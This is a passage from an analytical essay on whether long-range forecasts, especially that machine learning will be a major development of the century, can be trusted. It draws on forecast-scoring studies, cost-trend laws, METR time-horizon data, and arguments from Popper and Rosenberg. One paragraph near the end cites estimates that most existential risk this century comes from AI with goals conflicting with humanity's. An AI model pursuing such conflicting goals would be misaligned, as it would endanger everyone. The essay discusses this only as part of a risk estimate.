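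Forecasters have had little reason to try hard, since in the best-known exercises nobody involved seems to have checked the forecasts afterwards. It is also hard to tell why some forecasts did better than others. Trends may have beaten expert opinion in Mullins's study because they are a better method, or because people use them for subjects that change slowly, like population. Telling which would require an experiment that assigns methods to forecasters at random and gives them all the same questions.

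The sentence "machine learning will be a major development of the century" has nearly all of these faults. "Major" has at least four readings, no official source records it, and the sentence comes with no probability or baseline. Most people who say it will be dead before anyone can mark it. A version that someone could score might be:

> There is a 75% chance that machine learning will be among the five technologies named most often in a survey in January 2051. The survey will ask 200 randomly chosen members of the Economic History Association, or its successor, which five technologies did most to change how people lived and worked between 2001 and 2050. Any product, such as a chatbot, that depends mainly on rules a computer derived from data counts as machine learning.

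The 75% is only an example. For a baseline, the organisers could publish a list of 20 candidates now, including gene editing, solar panels and batteries. At most five can win, so a forecaster who knew nothing about them would give each a chance of no more than 25%. If machine learning wins, the 75% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.06 and a 25% baseline will have 0.56. If it loses, the scores swap. Forecasts for the other 19 candidates matter as much as the one for machine learning, because they would show whether a forecaster can tell important technologies from the rest.

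The organisers could give forecasters a reason to try by holding smaller surveys in 2031 and 2041 and paying prizes after each. They could also ask a randomly chosen half of the forecasters to start from economic history and the other half to start from trends, then compare the two groups' scores. The survey would replace an argument about the word "major" with a count, but it would still measure historians' opinions and cover only half the century.

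### Nuclear weapons and borders

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has come closest to running such a test. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997. Forecasters estimated the chance that each country on a list would declare itself a nuclear power, and carry out a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also forecast whether borders would change through secession, war or negotiation.

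The 1988 group had 13 people, including four specialists in nuclear proliferation. The 1997 group had 34, including 11 specialists in proliferation and nine in border disputes. The generalists were well-educated people who didn't specialise in the subject.

On 25-year forecasts about nuclear weapons, the specialists had an average Brier score of 0.05 and the generalists 0.08. A baseline of no change scored 0.12, and a baseline that gave every country the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance, scored 0.10. On 25-year forecasts about borders, specialists and generalists both scored 0.15, while the same baselines scored 0.23 and 0.17. Both groups therefore beat both baselines, but specialist knowledge helped only on nuclear weapons.

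A second measure, the area under the curve (AUC), shows how well a forecaster separates events from non-events. An official might act whenever a forecast reaches some threshold. A lower threshold catches more real cases but raises more false alarms. For example, acting whenever the specialists' five-year forecasts reached 30% would have caught 82% of the cases of proliferation and raised false alarms in 4% of the other cases. Plotting these two percentages for every threshold gives the curve.

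The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that the forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen country that got nuclear weapons than to a randomly chosen country that didn't, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose a forecaster gave probabilities of 60% and 30% to two countries that later got the bomb, and 40%, 10% and 0% to three that didn't. Matching each country that got the bomb with each one that didn't makes six pairs. The forecaster gave the higher probability to the country that got the bomb in every pair except the 30% and 40% one, so the AUC is 5 ÷ 6, or about 0.83.

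Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, report these scores:

| Subject and group | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Borders, both groups | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The AUC doesn't measure calibration, since halving every probability would leave the ranking the same. It also can't be calculated for a single event, which is another reason to forecast machine learning alongside its rivals.

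In *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, Poast suggests that specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons because the subject is so technical. Generalists overestimated how easy it is to build a bomb, whereas a well-informed newspaper reader can follow a border dispute about as well as a specialist. Tetlock and colleagues add that a country needs certain materials, skills and motives to get nuclear weapons, but borders change for many different reasons.

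Forecasts of what machine learning systems will be able to do seem more like forecasts about nuclear weapons, because they depend on known inputs such as chips and data. Forecasts of how those systems will change an economy are probably more like forecasts about borders. If so, specialists' forecasts deserve extra weight when they are about the systems' abilities, but not when they are about the systems' importance.

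The choice of questions also contributed a lot to the high scores. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving variables, for which between 5% and 25% of cases would change in 25 years. Because few cases changed, "no" was usually the right answer, and 65% of all forecasts were zero. The countries most likely to change also showed early signs, such as an active weapons programme. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". They chose a favourable test because they wanted to find out whether long-range forecasting was possible at all.

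The nuclear results also depend on just three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, because no others on the list went nuclear. On average, the specialists gave each of the three a 71% to 75% chance of doing so within 25 years. They gave Iran a 52% chance, and it hadn't declared a weapon by 2022.

More generally, forecasters often raised their probabilities too little when they moved from short periods to long ones. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in every five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Most people who gave at least 10% for five years raised their forecasts for longer periods by less than this formula requires. A technology's chance of becoming important varies between periods, but someone who adjusts a forecast for 2040 to get one for 2100 could easily adjust it too little.

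Poast also doubts that yes-or-no questions are the right test, because a good theory usually gives a conditional answer. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer forecast that Europe would return to large-scale war, assuming that NATO would dissolve. NATO expanded instead, which is a reasonable defence against the common view that his forecast failed, but also means that it can't count as a success. Similarly, a forecast that machine learning will transform medicine if regulators allow it couldn't be judged right or wrong if they didn't. Forecasters could address this by also giving a probability that the condition will be met.

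### Grading famous futurists

Karnofsky has argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity. A common reply is that futurists have a terrible record, so he hired Arb Research, a consultancy, to check. The firm scored predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, often called the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. Karnofsky chose them because they thought seriously about technology but were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions.

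Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and none of their fiction. It marked each prediction right, wrong or unclear, and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient). The table covers predictions for at least 30 years ahead. The last two columns exclude unclear predictions, and "difficult" means a rating of 4 or 5.

| Author | Right | Wrong | Unclear | Hit rate | Hit rate, difficult only |
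|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to study documents and read books, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. He wrongly expected ground vehicles to float a foot or two above the road. Many of Clarke's correct predictions were that progress would be less exciting than people hoped. Some of Heinlein's were very safe, such as his prediction that nobody would invent time travel.

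Karnofsky calls the overall record "fine". He admits that there is no benchmark for this and that the judgment depends on how hard the predictions look to the reader. Most of the predictions also had no clear date, so Arb usually filled in the author's average.

A programmer who graded a different set of futurists on his blog was much harsher. He took his main sample from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that they all had poor records. Patrick Dixon got 10% of his predictions right, the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. Several others had made predictions too vague or too distant to score.

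Part of the difference comes from who was sampled. People usually get onto a list of futurists by making bold predictions, whereas Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein would have been just as famous without making any. Karnofsky's sample is therefore the fairer test of whether thoughtful people can see decades ahead, though the programmer's is a better guide to people who make their living from predictions.

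The grading rule can matter even more. Across all three writers, Arb marked 171 predictions right and 218 wrong, a hit rate of 44%. Counting the 69 unclear ones as misses lowers it to 37%. A very strict critic might also give credit only for difficult predictions but keep the easy ones in the total. That would leave 25 hits out of 458, or 5%, which is as low as the programmer's scores.

Graders disagree widely about Kurzweil's record. He has claimed that 86% of his predictions were right, but a programmer who checked a Wikipedia list that an article had cited in support of that claim put the figure at 7%. Karnofsky reports two other assessments, both of predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. About half of the predictions for 2009 were rated true or weakly true, but for 2019, false predictions outnumbered true ones by almost three to one.

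A perfect score can be just as misleading. The economist Bryan Caplan got 100% from the programmer, mostly by betting against other people's rash predictions. This takes good judgment, but someone using his method would rarely identify a major new technology in advance.

The programmer also looked for what separated good predictors from bad ones. The worst tended to apply one big idea to every subject. Kurzweil, for example, expected accelerating growth almost everywhere. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and would be rising by more than a year every year within ten years. In the United States it was rising by about 0.2 years a year. The better predictors knew their own subject in detail and had learned from earlier mistakes.

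The programmer chose those better predictors from memory, so this is weaker evidence than his scores for the futurists on the list. It still suggests that a forecast of machine learning's importance deserves more trust if it is based on detailed knowledge of how hospitals or factories work than on a single upward trend.

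## Extrapolating technology trends over decades

In Mullins's sample, forecasts based on trends did better than expert opinion, even though some of the worst futurists saw the same upward curve everywhere. Extending a technology's record of falling costs is the only method of technology forecasting that researchers have tested statistically on dozens of cases. Their tests show how quickly such forecasts go wrong. This is discouraging for machine learning, because its records cover between three and sixteen years and 74 years of the century remain.

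### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, a founder of the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers have since extended his law to any technology that gets cheaper by about the same percentage each year:

cost after t years = c₀ × e^(−rt)

Here c₀ is the starting cost and r is the yearly rate of improvement. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft production, had proposed that cost depends instead on Q, the total number of units made so far:

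cost = c₁ × Q^(−w)

The exponent w determines how much each doubling of total production cuts the cost. Under Wright's law, a technology improves because people make more of it and learn from doing so, whereas under Moore's law it improves with time regardless of what anyone does.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested Wright's law, Moore's law and four others on 62 technologies, including transistors and beer. They fitted each law to the data up to a past year, then compared its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. A law that combined the two fitted the past well but forecast badly. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

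The near tie has a simple explanation, which Devendra Sahal gave in 1979. Suppose an industry's total production grows by 25% a year and its costs fall by 10% a year. Production then doubles about every three years, and costs fall by 28% with each doubling. Both laws fit this history perfectly. Production did grow roughly exponentially in almost all of the 62 cases. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) likewise found that when one law's forecast was too high, the other's usually was too, by a similar amount.

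Wright's law and Moore's law diverge when production stops growing exponentially. If yearly output levels off, each doubling of total production takes longer than the last, so costs fall more and more slowly under Wright's law but at the same rate as before under Moore's. No industry can grow by 25% a year until 2100, because it would end up 15 million times its present size. The choice between the two laws could therefore matter a great deal over the 74 years to 2100, even though it hardly matters over ten.

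### How the error grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far to trust Moore's law. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year − r + shock

The shocks are random, with a typical size K, and they accumulate. A shortage that raises the cost this year also raises the starting point for every later year. The forecaster estimates r from a record of m yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead. The expected squared error in the logarithm is then:

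K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The middle fraction accounts for uncertainty about K and is close to 1 when the record is long. In the last bracket, τ accounts for future shocks and τ²/m for the possibility that the forecaster has misjudged the rate. An error of one percentage point in the rate changes the forecast cost by only 5% after five years, but by a factor of two after 70. When a forecast covers a longer period than the record, a misjudged rate is the larger source of error.

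For example, suppose a product costs $100 today, its cost has fallen by an average of 10% a year, and K is known to be 0.15, about the figure for solar panels. The table gives the central forecast and the range that should contain the outcome about 95% of the time.

| Years ahead | Central forecast | Range with a 30-year record | Range with a 10-year record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $59 | $29 to $122 | $26 to $134 |
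| 20 | $12 | $2 to $69 | $1 to $124 |
| 70 | 6 cents | 0.06 cents to $6 | 0.005 cents to $76 |

The direction of a strong trend is much safer to forecast than its size. With the shorter record, the top of the 70-year range is more than a million times the bottom, but the same figures give only about a 2% chance that the product will cost at least as much in 70 years as it does now.

Real errors are larger than this because good and bad years tend to come in runs, which roughly doubles the squared error. In the example, that raises the top of the 70-year range from $6 to about $33 for the longer record, and raises the 2% chance to about 6% for the shorter one.

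With this correction, the formula did well in Farmer and Lafond's test. They made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, each based on only five yearly changes. The errors grew with the horizon about as predicted, and shrank when forecasts used longer records. More than about 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

The test makes the method look a little more accurate than it is, though, because Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies that had shown no clear improvement over their whole record. A forecaster in 1970 couldn't have known to leave out nuclear electricity, for example, which became more expensive.

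The test also provides almost no evidence about forecasts as far ahead as 2100. Only one of its records, the price of American milk, is longer than 40 years, so all the forecasts it could check more than 34 years ahead come from that record.

### Machine learning's short records

Machine learning has its own version of Wright's law, called a scaling law. It relates a language model's average error in predicting the next word to the amount of computing used to train it, C:

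error = E + k ÷ C^0.15

E is the part of the error that no amount of computing removes, and k is a constant. The exponent follows from experiments in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind. It applies when developers enlarge the model and its training data in the best proportions. Each tenfold increase in computing then reduces the error above E by about 30%.

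A scaling law contains no dates, so a forecaster who uses one also has to predict how fast computing will grow. Nor does it tell anyone which abilities a model will have at a given level of error. Forecasters therefore usually extend one of these trends directly:

| Measure | Length of record | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used to train the largest models | 16 years, from 2010 | 4.4-fold growth each year |
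| Epoch Capabilities Index | 3.5 years, from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra | From 126 to 167, lately about 14 points a year |
| METR's 50% time horizon | 7 years, from GPT-2 | Doubled every seven months at first, lately about every four |

The index figures come from Epoch AI's data pages of September 2026. Epoch's points have no natural unit, so nobody can tell whether going from 150 to 160 is as big a step as going from 140 to 150. METR's measure is easier to interpret because it is based on how long tasks take skilled people. GPT-4 completed about half of the software tasks that take them four minutes.

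In May 2026 METR called time-horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable because its collection contained so few tasks that long. It published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models are weaker where success takes judgment. For example, when METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff didn't consider any of the tests useful.

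METR's scale is uneven even within its range. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that those taking people 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases on METR's graph. For 29% of the tasks, the human time was an expert's estimate, often because too few people had succeeded. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential rise, and their estimates of AI ability, once rescaled, follow METR's graph almost exactly. But they see no reason why longer tasks should get harder at the same rate as the current ones, which stop at about 30 hours.

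The pace of improvement may also be changing. Anthropic let METR study its internal data from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as one sudden jump with no change of pace. The case for acceleration depends on unreleased models, and outsiders can't check it because Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence from the published report. Real acceleration would make long extrapolations less reliable, because Farmer and Lafond's formula assumes a constant average rate.

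Seven years of data are too few to extend METR's trend to 2100. The time horizon would double 127 times by then at one doubling every seven months, or 222 times at one every four months. The resulting horizons differ by a factor of about 10²⁸, even though both rates come from the same graph. Neither horizon would be meaningful, because nobody could time a person on a task longer than about 80,000 hours, roughly a whole working life, and the trend would pass that point within four to seven years, starting from 16 hours.

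The records support some weaker forecasts. Seven years of steady growth is a good reason to expect AI to complete considerably longer checkable tasks in 2030 than it does now. The record for computing prices is longer. The price of a given amount of graphics-chip performance fell 98% between 2007 and 2024, so a forecaster can reasonably look another 17 years ahead. Even at half that rate of improvement, the computing needed to run one of today's models would cost about 87% less by 2043. That would help machine learning spread to most lines of work without any new discovery, which is all that the weakest reading of the importance forecast requires.

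### S-curves

No real quantity grows exponentially forever. Many follow an S-curve, also called a logistic curve, which rises exponentially at first, is steepest halfway to its ceiling, and then levels off. Early on, nobody can tell an S-curve from an exponential curve. The table compares a quantity that doubles every period with one that starts the same way but has a ceiling of 1,000.

| Periods | Exponential | S-curve |
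|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

After five periods the gap is only 3%, far too small to detect in data as noisy as METR's. An S-curve with a ceiling of a million would look the same at that stage, so even someone who correctly expects growth to level off can't tell from the early data how high the ceiling is.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's results up to November 2025. The curve passed closer to the points than METR's exponential did, and its halfway point was in June 2025, which implied that growth was already slowing. The comparison of fit isn't quite fair, because the S-curve was chosen to minimise errors in minutes, whereas METR had minimised errors in the logarithm of minutes.

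Their curve soon proved wrong. If June 2025 was halfway up the curve, the ceiling was twice the value at that date. GPT-5 came out two months later, so no model should have reached twice GPT-5's time horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-5 at 214 minutes, which makes the ceiling about seven hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

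Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which ability is the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning, the training that teaches a language model to work through a problem in steps. As the first curve flattened in 2024, the second drove further growth, and the product of the two looked exponential. The model's forecasts stay close to METR's until July 2026 and then level off. METR's November results are evidence against the levelling off, but they cover only a few months after the two forecasts diverge.

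Ge and colleagues set out to show only that the data can't rule out an end to progress, and they are right. If exponential growth comes from a series of S-curves, then extending it to 2100 assumes that researchers will keep finding new methods as good as reasoning, each in time to replace the last. They may well, since chip makers managed it for half a century, but seven years of test results are very little evidence either way.

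### Data, power, chips and money

Training computing can't keep growing 4.4-fold a year for long, because several of the things it depends on would run out.

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in *Will we run out of data?* (2024) that people have written about 300 trillion words and word-pieces of usable public text, and that the largest models would run out of it between 2026 and 2032. The usual reply is that models can also learn from their own attempts at problems, though this works only where a computer can check the answers.

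Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists Colossus 2 as the largest, at about 946 megawatts. After nine more doublings, a single site would use roughly as much electricity as the whole United States does now. Companies can build their own power stations and spread a training run over several sites, which might provide a few of those doublings.

One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and a new factory takes years to build, but supply has kept growing quickly so far. Fortune reported in August 2026 that Nvidia, the main designer of these chips, had doubled its quarterly revenue in a year to $96 billion, although some of the increase may reflect higher prices.

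Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up 77% from the year before, according to Tom's Hardware. After seven more years of growth at that rate, their spending would exceed the current output of the American economy. Investors could fund another year or two of such growth in the hope of future revenue, but after that customers would have to pay for it.

None of these limits seems close. Infobae reports that METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing or data over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about the obstacles several times. Based on the figures above, growth in computing will probably slow sharply in the 2030s.

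If computing grew more slowly, progress would slow but not stop. At 4.4-fold growth a year, computing increases tenfold about every year and a half. At 40% a year, a tenfold increase, and the 30% cut in removable error that comes with it, would take nearly seven years. Better algorithms, which have contributed all along, could make up some of the difference. The growth models in which machines do research imply that better algorithms could make up all of it, but only if ideas don't get harder to find too quickly.

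### A trend in capability is not a trend in importance

A cost curve doesn't show how much a technology will matter, because that depends on what people can do with the technology once it is cheap. In Farmer and Lafond's data, acrylic fibre and solar panels both got cheaper by about 10% a year. Solar panels may change how the world gets its energy, while acrylic fibre mostly made jumpers cheaper, and a forecaster could not have predicted this difference from the cost curves alone.

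Tests of AI have the same limitation, and they tend to use tasks that a computer can mark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares test results with figures on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. Between June and October 2026, the length of the real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than it would have on METR's trend. Naam concludes that the famous graphs badly overstate what AI can do at work.

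Four months at one company is also a short record, and people tend to hand over harder tasks as the tools improve, which would hide some of the progress. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found that across a broad range of economically relevant tasks, the time a task took people was a poor guide to whether AI could do it. If so, an employer who knows that AI can manage 16-hour programming tasks can infer little about 16-hour tasks in accounting or nursing.

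A forecaster could instead extrapolate a measure closer to importance, such as the share of working hours that people spend using generative AI. American surveys have measured this share only since 2024, so they provide at most two yearly changes, and Farmer and Lafond's formula requires more than three.

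## Arguments that long-horizon forecasts cannot be trusted

Time will partly solve the problem of short records. Other objections would apply even if we had a century of data on machine learning, because they concern what anyone can know about the future, who makes the forecasts and how people choose their examples. Most of these objections are stronger against forecasts of particular inventions, uses and dates than against the forecast of machine learning's importance, which doesn't depend on those details. Some are still good reasons to lower the probability of that forecast.

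### Popper on future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that nobody could predict the course of history. Mises Wire sets out the argument he summarised in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) in three steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge by rational methods.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

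The argument depends mainly on its second step, that nobody can describe a future discovery in advance. To describe today what scientists will discover in 2050, you would have to know it today, and then it wouldn't be a discovery of 2050. For example, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, in 2017. Anyone who had described it fully in 2010 would have invented it in 2010. A forecast about 2100 has to cover 74 more years of such discoveries.

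Popper limited this conclusion in the book's preface, which *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes. He called his argument "perfectly compatible with the possibility of testing social theories" by predicting what will happen under certain conditions. The argument rules out a prediction only to the extent that new knowledge will affect the outcome.

A forecaster can separate the effects of existing methods from the content of future discoveries. If all research on machine learning stopped tomorrow, firms would still take years to fit today's methods into their work. Forecasting how far they would get requires knowledge of prices, habits and laws, but not of future science. That knowledge is enough to make the weakest version of the importance forecast, which is that most people and firms will rely on machine learning.

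People can sometimes forecast the pace of discovery without knowing its content. *Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) describes Gordon Moore's 1975 forecast that the number of components on a chip, which had been doubling every year, would soon double only about every two years. Moore expected a new kind of memory chip, the charge-coupled device, to pack components so tightly that clever design could save little more space. The new chips failed because natural background radiation disturbed them. The doubling time still settled at about two years, although the slowdown came earlier than Moore had expected.

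A forecaster can also allow for unknown discoveries by giving them a probability. Suppose machine learning has an 85% chance of being a major development if nothing unforeseen overtakes it, and a 40% chance if something does. If the chance of being overtaken is 30%, the overall probability is 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.40, or about 72%. The forecaster doesn't need to know what the discovery would be. But there is very little evidence for the 30%, for the reason Popper gave. The problem is worst for the more ambitious readings, such as lasting faster growth, because they depend most on discoveries that nobody has made.

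### Rosenberg on unforeseen uses

The reply to Popper assumes that people can judge the effects of a method they already have. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argues in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* that they usually can't, because an invention's value depends on later inventions that make it useful.

His best example is the laser. Patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, at first refused to apply for a patent on it because light waves had never mattered to communications. Lasers later transformed the telephone network, but only in combination with optical fibre, which was still too crude for telephone calls in the early 1960s. The lawyers would have had to foresee better fibre to see what the laser was worth to their employer. The best transatlantic cable in 1966 could carry 138 conversations at once, while the first fibre-optic one,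 in 1988, could carry 40,000.

People with much more technical knowledge than lawyers made similar mistakes. Howard Aiken, a pioneer of the computer, said in 1956 that if the same basic design turned out to suit both differential equations and department store bills, it would be "the most amazing coincidence that I have ever encountered". Computers were soon doing both. Thomas Watson, the president of IBM, rejected the idea of a large market for computers in the late 1940s. Rosenberg partly defends him, because an early computer had 18,000 vacuum tubes, filled a room more than 100 feet long and was very unreliable. Few customers would have wanted that machine, but Watson failed to anticipate how much smaller, cheaper and more reliable it would become.

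Rosenberg thinks "ignorance" may be a better word than "uncertainty" for how little people know about what a new technology will do, because they often lack even slightly informative probabilities. If that is true of machine learning, the 70% probability that LEAP experts gave to it being a technology of the century means very little.

His examples can't support such a strong conclusion. He calls them anecdotal and says he deliberately chose many of the twentieth century's most important innovations, so most of the errors he describes are underestimates. They don't show how often technologies fell short of high expectations.

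The people in these stories were also wrong about particular uses, which a forecast of importance doesn't have to specify. Kahn and Wiener were right in 1967 that lasers would have many uses, and they didn't need to foresee compact discs or laser eye surgery to predict that. Machine learning is further along now than the computer was in the 1940s. The perceptron of 1958 was probably machine learning's equivalent of the room full of vacuum tubes, and banks, hospitals and programmers now use the perceptron's descendants every day.

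Rosenberg's argument still makes any list of machine learning's main uses in 2080 close to worthless. It also means the size of machine learning's effect could depend on complements that arrive late or never, such as cheap, capable robots or reliable ways to check an AI system's work. Unforeseen uses could make machine learning more important than anyone expects, but we can't estimate how likely that is from a sample of successes.

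### Rivals, wars and political choices

A promising technology can also lose out to a newer one. Communications satellites had excellent prospects until fibre optics overtook them in the 1980s. Doctors had been using optical fibres to look inside patients' digestive systems, but by the 1990s they were getting much sharper images from electronic sensors called charge-coupled devices, a technology that had failed as computer memory. A forecaster in 1975 would have needed a lot of luck to rank satellites, optical fibres and charge-coupled devices correctly.

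Several developments can be major at once, as electricity, cars and computers were in the twentieth century, so a forecast that machine learning will be important doesn't require ranking it against other technologies. Suppose five technologies, including machine learning and gene editing, each have an independent 50% chance of becoming major this century, and any that do are equally likely to be the most important. Each then has a 19% chance of being the most important. If gene editing became certain to be major, machine learning's chance of being the most important would fall, but its chance of being major would still be 50%.

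A rival matters more if it does the same jobs better, as fibre optics did for most long-distance calls. The broad definition of machine learning makes the forecast more likely to hold, because any successor to neural networks would still count if it derived its rules from data. A substitute would have to work without learning from data, and nothing of that kind looks close. But the broad definition also makes the forecast less informative, a bit like a forecast in 1800 that engines of some kind would be important.

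War could delay machine learning or speed it up. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences judged a gas turbine for aircraft impractical because it would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower. Within a year the British, who were at war, were running a turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower. A war over Taiwan would probably delay machine learning, because TSMC's chip factories are there. But chips already in use elsewhere and published methods would survive, and even a ten-year delay would matter much less to a forecast for the century than to one for 2040.

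Politics may be a more serious threat to these forecasts. In a comment published with Rosenberg's paper, the economic historian Joel Mokyr adds that inventions often meet resistance from people who stand to lose from them or simply disapprove. He considers political and economic institutions as hard to predict as technology. Governments can stop a promising technology at home, as China did when it ended its great ocean voyages in the 1430s, at a time when its largest ships were far bigger than any in Europe. But European rulers kept sending out ships, and ocean travel changed the world anyway. To stop machine learning, nearly all the countries able to develop it would have to agree to do so and keep to the agreement for decades. Limits on its use in particular places, such as courts or schools, seem much more likely, and would reduce its effect without ending it.

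The most extreme shock would be a catastrophe that killed everyone or permanently ruined humanity's prospects. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of one within the century at about one in six. MacAskill (2020) notes in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* that nearly two-thirds of this estimated risk comes from AI whose goals conflict with ours. If learned systems caused such a catastrophe, the forecast that machine learning will be important would still have come true. The other causes add up to about 6% or 7%, so someone who accepts Ord's figures should subtract at most that much from the forecast's probability to allow for them. These figures are one person's informed guesses, but if they are roughly right, catastrophes unrelated to AI are a fairly small part of the uncertainty.

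### Forecasters with something to sell

Many of the people who forecast great things for machine learning sell it, invest in it or need grants to study it. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, show why forecasts from such people can be much too optimistic even if nobody lies. They interviewed people involved in xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs or tissue into humans. In the early 1990s, genetic engineering seemed about to stop patients' bodies from rejecting pig organs, and a leading company in Britain expected to start clinical trials in 1996. Researchers got past the first kind of rejection but then ran into others. By the time of the interviews, many of them thought the early promises had been naive.

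Promoters could still profit from such promises, because a company's shares rise when investors believe in its technology, whether or not the technology later works. As expectations fade, the promoters can move on to a newer field, while investors, patients and governments bear most of the loss.

The interviews also suggested that people learn less from such disappointments than they should. A kidney surgeon who admitted that he and his colleagues had underestimated the obstacles to pig organs expected far fewer with stem cells, then an exciting new field. A biotechnology researcher closer to the laboratory work predicted that stem cells would face the same obstacles. This fits what the sociologist Donald MacKenzie called the certainty trough, in which the people who produce knowledge are less sure of it than the people who use it. Brown and Michael add that the same scientist can be cautious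 as a researcher and confident as an entrepreneur. An AI company's public forecasts therefore deserve less weight than its engineers' private estimates, when those are available.

Forecasts can also attract the money that makes them come true. Moore's law is the usual example. In *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*, van Gerven quotes Moore as saying that the law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress". Chip makers scheduled their products around the expected doubling, which helped sustain it. Similarly, forecasts about AI persuade investors to pay for chips and data centres, which make AI systems more capable.

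The objection is that the investment may not be independent evidence, since the investors may have read the same forecasts as everyone else. A forecast that comes true because people believed it is still a true forecast. But money can't fulfil every expectation, as pig organs show. American regulators didn't clear formal trials of pig kidneys until 2025, 29 years after the date the company had in mind. Expectations seem most likely to fulfil themselves where the main obstacle is a lack of money. That is true of data centres, but much less so of a hospital that would have to change who makes its decisions.

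Mollick found that Moore's law looks so accurate partly because people kept changing it. Moore's doubling time was one year in 1965 and two years in 1975, and journalists often give it as 18 months. Over 20 years, doubling every year multiplies the number of components by about a million, while doubling every two years multiplies it by about a thousand. Yet people remember these as one successful prediction. Believers in machine learning could likewise score their forecast as correct by choosing whichever meaning of "major" has come true.

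Financial interest can also bias forecasts downward. Western Union, a telegraph company, declined to buy Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patent for $100,000, and makers of large computers dismissed the personal computer as a toy. The best check on either bias is to ask people with no stake in the answer, and LEAP's superforecasters largely agreed with its experts. The forecast that machine learning will be important is therefore unlikely to be only a sales pitch, but a seller's predicted date for a particular product still deserves strong skepticism.

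### Experts who denied what was coming

Some writers distrust confident sceptics for the opposite reason, that experts have denied inventions shortly before they arrived. Ord, in his book *The Precipice* (2020), and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, both tell stories of this kind:

- In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction soon after reading a report of the speech.
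- In 1939 Enrico Fermi considered a chain reaction in uranium only a remote possibility. In 1942 he ran the first one.
- In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years. The two of them flew in 1903.

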